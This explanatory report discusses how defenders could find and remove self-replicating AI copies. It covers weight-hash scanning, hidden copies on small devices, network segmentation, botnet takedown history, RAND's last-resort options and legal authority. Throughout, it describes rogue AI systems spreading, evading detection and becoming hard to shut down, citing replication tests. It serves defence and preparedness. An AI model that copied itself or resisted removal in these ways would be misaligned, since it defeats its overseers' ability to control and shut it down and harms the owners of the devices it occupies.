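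The weights vary less than the set-up around them, so a company could search its disks for files whose hashes match those of well-known open-weight models. This would find only versions whose hashes the company had listed, and a match would show that a model was present but not what it was doing. A match would still be worth investigating on a machine that isn't expected to run a language model, such as a payroll server.

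Small models on cheap devices are harder to find and remove. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a 'Digital Slime Mold'* that Anthropic expects home and small-business devices to be early targets because they have little protection and more of them now contain AI chips. Copies on such devices could go unnoticed for a long time, as ordinary malware has. Kutscher reports that BRICKSTORM, which infects network equipment, has gone undetected for nearly 400 days. Such equipment often can't run normal security software. Many companies also delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they find the malware they can no longer tell how it got in.

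An AI agent that spreads without copying its model's weights would leave no large transfer to detect. *Personality self-replicators* gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that would need to copy only a few text files. A company that runs the model behind such agents can still look for many accounts sending similar instructions and close those accounts.

### Repairing and dividing networks

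Removing a copy achieves little if another can enter through the same flaw, as happened with the Morris worm. Most of the necessary repairs are familiar. Sabin (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* that patching known flaws, replacing leaked passwords and closing services that shouldn't be open to the internet still make many attacks by AI agents harder. Jack Cable of the security company Corridor told Sabin that the agents mostly use kinds of flaws that defenders have known about for decades.

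However, patches often come too late. Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before its patch came out. Companies therefore also use network segmentation, which divides a network into parts that cannot freely contact each other, so an intruder in one part does not automatically reach the rest.

Segmentation seems very likely to help against an AI worm, because each barrier is another thing the worm has to get through, but nobody has measured how much it helps. Guan and colleagues let every machine contact every other. Wright describes an Anthropic test with two groups of eight machines and a gateway between them, but the researchers handled the break-ins and the installation of the model on the AI system's behalf.

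Cutting connections can also create more copies. Shoch and Hupp's worms were designed to keep running on a fixed number of machines. If somebody disconnected the middle of the network while a worm was running on one machine at each end, each half treated the other as lost and started a replacement on another machine. When the connection came back, there were two worms. An AI system with instructions to replace lost copies might do the same.

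Owners usually need somebody to tell them that their machines hold a copy before they can remove it. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems during tests, according to Sabin. OpenAI had its own records of what those agents did, but nobody would have such records for a worm that a stranger released.

### Internet providers, cloud companies and model hubs

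A cloud company can suspend a rented machine within minutes of identifying it. Internet providers can block traffic to and from a customer's device, but they can't remove software from it. In December 2024, Germany's cybersecurity agency had the larger providers redirect traffic from about 30,000 media players and digital picture frames that came with malware called Badbox preinstalled. This cut the devices off from the criminals who controlled them but left the malware in place. By July 2025, a successor to Badbox had infected more than ten million devices worldwide, according to a lawsuit by Google.

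A copy that carries its own model might keep working without a controller. The provider would then have to disconnect the device completely, which may mean cutting off a household until someone finds the infected television box. Few providers would do this to thousands of customers without a legal order.

Model hubs such as Hugging Face could delete the weights that a worm uses. This would stop copies that download their weights from the hub, but most of the successful copies in the Palisade tests took the weights directly from the previous machine. Thousands of people may also have downloaded a popular model before its deletion. The hub could help investigators more by checking, before it deletes the model, which addresses had recently downloaded the files, although most would belong to ordinary users.

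### The record of botnet takedowns

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that someone controls remotely. Police and technology companies have been breaking up botnets for years, but the results usually last only months.

In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, one of the largest botnets of its time. In April, they used those servers to send infected computers an update that removed the malware. Emotet returned in November. In August 2023, the FBI and its partners carried out a similar operation against Qakbot, which had infected more than 700,000 computers, and new Qakbot attacks appeared in December. In both cases, people who knew how to rebuild the botnet were still free.

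These operations were worthwhile, since months without a large botnet spare many victims. But they worked through the botnet's own control servers, and an AI worm that plans its own attacks may not have any. In 2014, police broke up GameOver Zeus, a decentralised botnet, after long preparation by several countries and private companies. Its machines still had to exchange messages to receive orders, and investigators could interfere with those messages. If copies of an AI system never contacted each other, investigators would have to find them one at a time.

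Emotet needed its operators to come back. With autonomous copies, one forgotten machine could be enough.

### Last-resort options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines what the United States could do about an AI system that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. It covers only measures with global reach that one country might take quickly by itself, so it leaves out, for example, cutting the power to particular data centres.

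The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. One explosion produces a strong enough pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless metal building weakens the pulse tenfold, so many data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option, but these problems seem to justify a firmer conclusion.

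Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but very hard, because the internet has no central switch. The United States would need control of most of the large networks that carry international traffic, many of them foreign. It could more easily disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run the system's top-level servers are based in the US. But stored copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI system could use numerical addresses directly. Physically shutting down the internet would mean disconnecting more than 1,000 exchange points, as well as undersea cables, satellites and private links.

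Even a successful shutdown of the internet would only slow the spread. People would still have to remove the existing copies and coordinate that work offline. Administrators who disconnected from the network during the 1988 Morris worm outbreak had the same difficulty on a much smaller scale.

The third option is to send out software against the AI system. Vermeer considers "digital vermin", which would multiply and use up the computing power the AI system needs, and "hunter/killer AI", which would track down copies and delete them. Shoch and Hupp mention a precursor from the early 1970s. A program called Creeper moved between computers on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, and another called Reaper went after copies of Creeper and logged them out.

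Creeper did not resist removal, and later attempts to remove worms went less smoothly. In 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed the Blaster worm and installed Microsoft's patch, but its traffic overloaded many networks. A hunter/killer AI would have the advantage of running on whole data centres, while the rogue system would have only captured machines. But the restrictions that kept the hunter/killer under human control might make it too weak to win. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative.

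The study concludes that none of these tools is reliable, and that governments should therefore plan with their partners before a crisis and put most of their effort into prevention. This follows from the evidence, but the study's limits also make the outlook seem bleaker than it is. It leaves out measures such as dividing networks and switching off particular machines, which would help most in any less extreme case.

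### Who has the authority to act

Owners can clean their own machines, but no single authority can order the removal of copies everywhere. Since 2016, a judge in the United States has been able to issue one warrant for infected computers in many districts. The FBI announced in January 2025 that it had used such warrants to delete the PlugX malware from about 4,200 American computers. Police in other countries need their own legal basis. The US cybersecurity agency CISA can order civilian federal agencies to patch or disconnect their systems, but it can mostly only advise private companies.

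Laws on AI incidents deal mainly with reporting. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the number of copies doubled every three days, it would grow 32-fold within the 15-day limit. The law also would not help if the worm used an old open-weight model and nobody knew who had released the worm.

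Public preparation for a larger emergency consists mostly of studies and exercises. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss of control over an AI system as a problem for emergency planners. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They most needed to establish who or what was behind the attack, because the right international response depended on it. A government that blamed a rival state for an AI system's actions could start a conflict with the country whose help it needed to remove the copies.

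How much planning is justified depends partly on the likelihood of such an emergency, about which experts disagree sharply. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, warns that a rogue AI may soon be able to copy itself to thousands of computers and that nobody could then switch it off, Futurism reports. Anthropic says that a replicator on small devices "would be challenging to shut down", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). Marco Figueroa, who leads Mozilla's bug bounty programme, accused Anthropic of marketing through fear, Wright reports.

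Defenders have repeatedly stopped large botnets from doing most of their damage, but they have seldom cleaned every infected machine. An AI worm on neglected devices would probably follow the same pattern, at least while the models that fit on those devices remain slow and unreliable. Anthropic recommends both making systems harder to infect and preparing for replicators that are "here to stay".

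*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* gives another reason to start with defences at the target: they work regardless of who released an AI system or why, and they work against open-weight models too. The essay is about superintelligent attackers, against which such defences may well fail. But a patched machine with a strong password is already a serious obstacle to the small models in current experiments, and its owner doesn't have to wait for an international plan.
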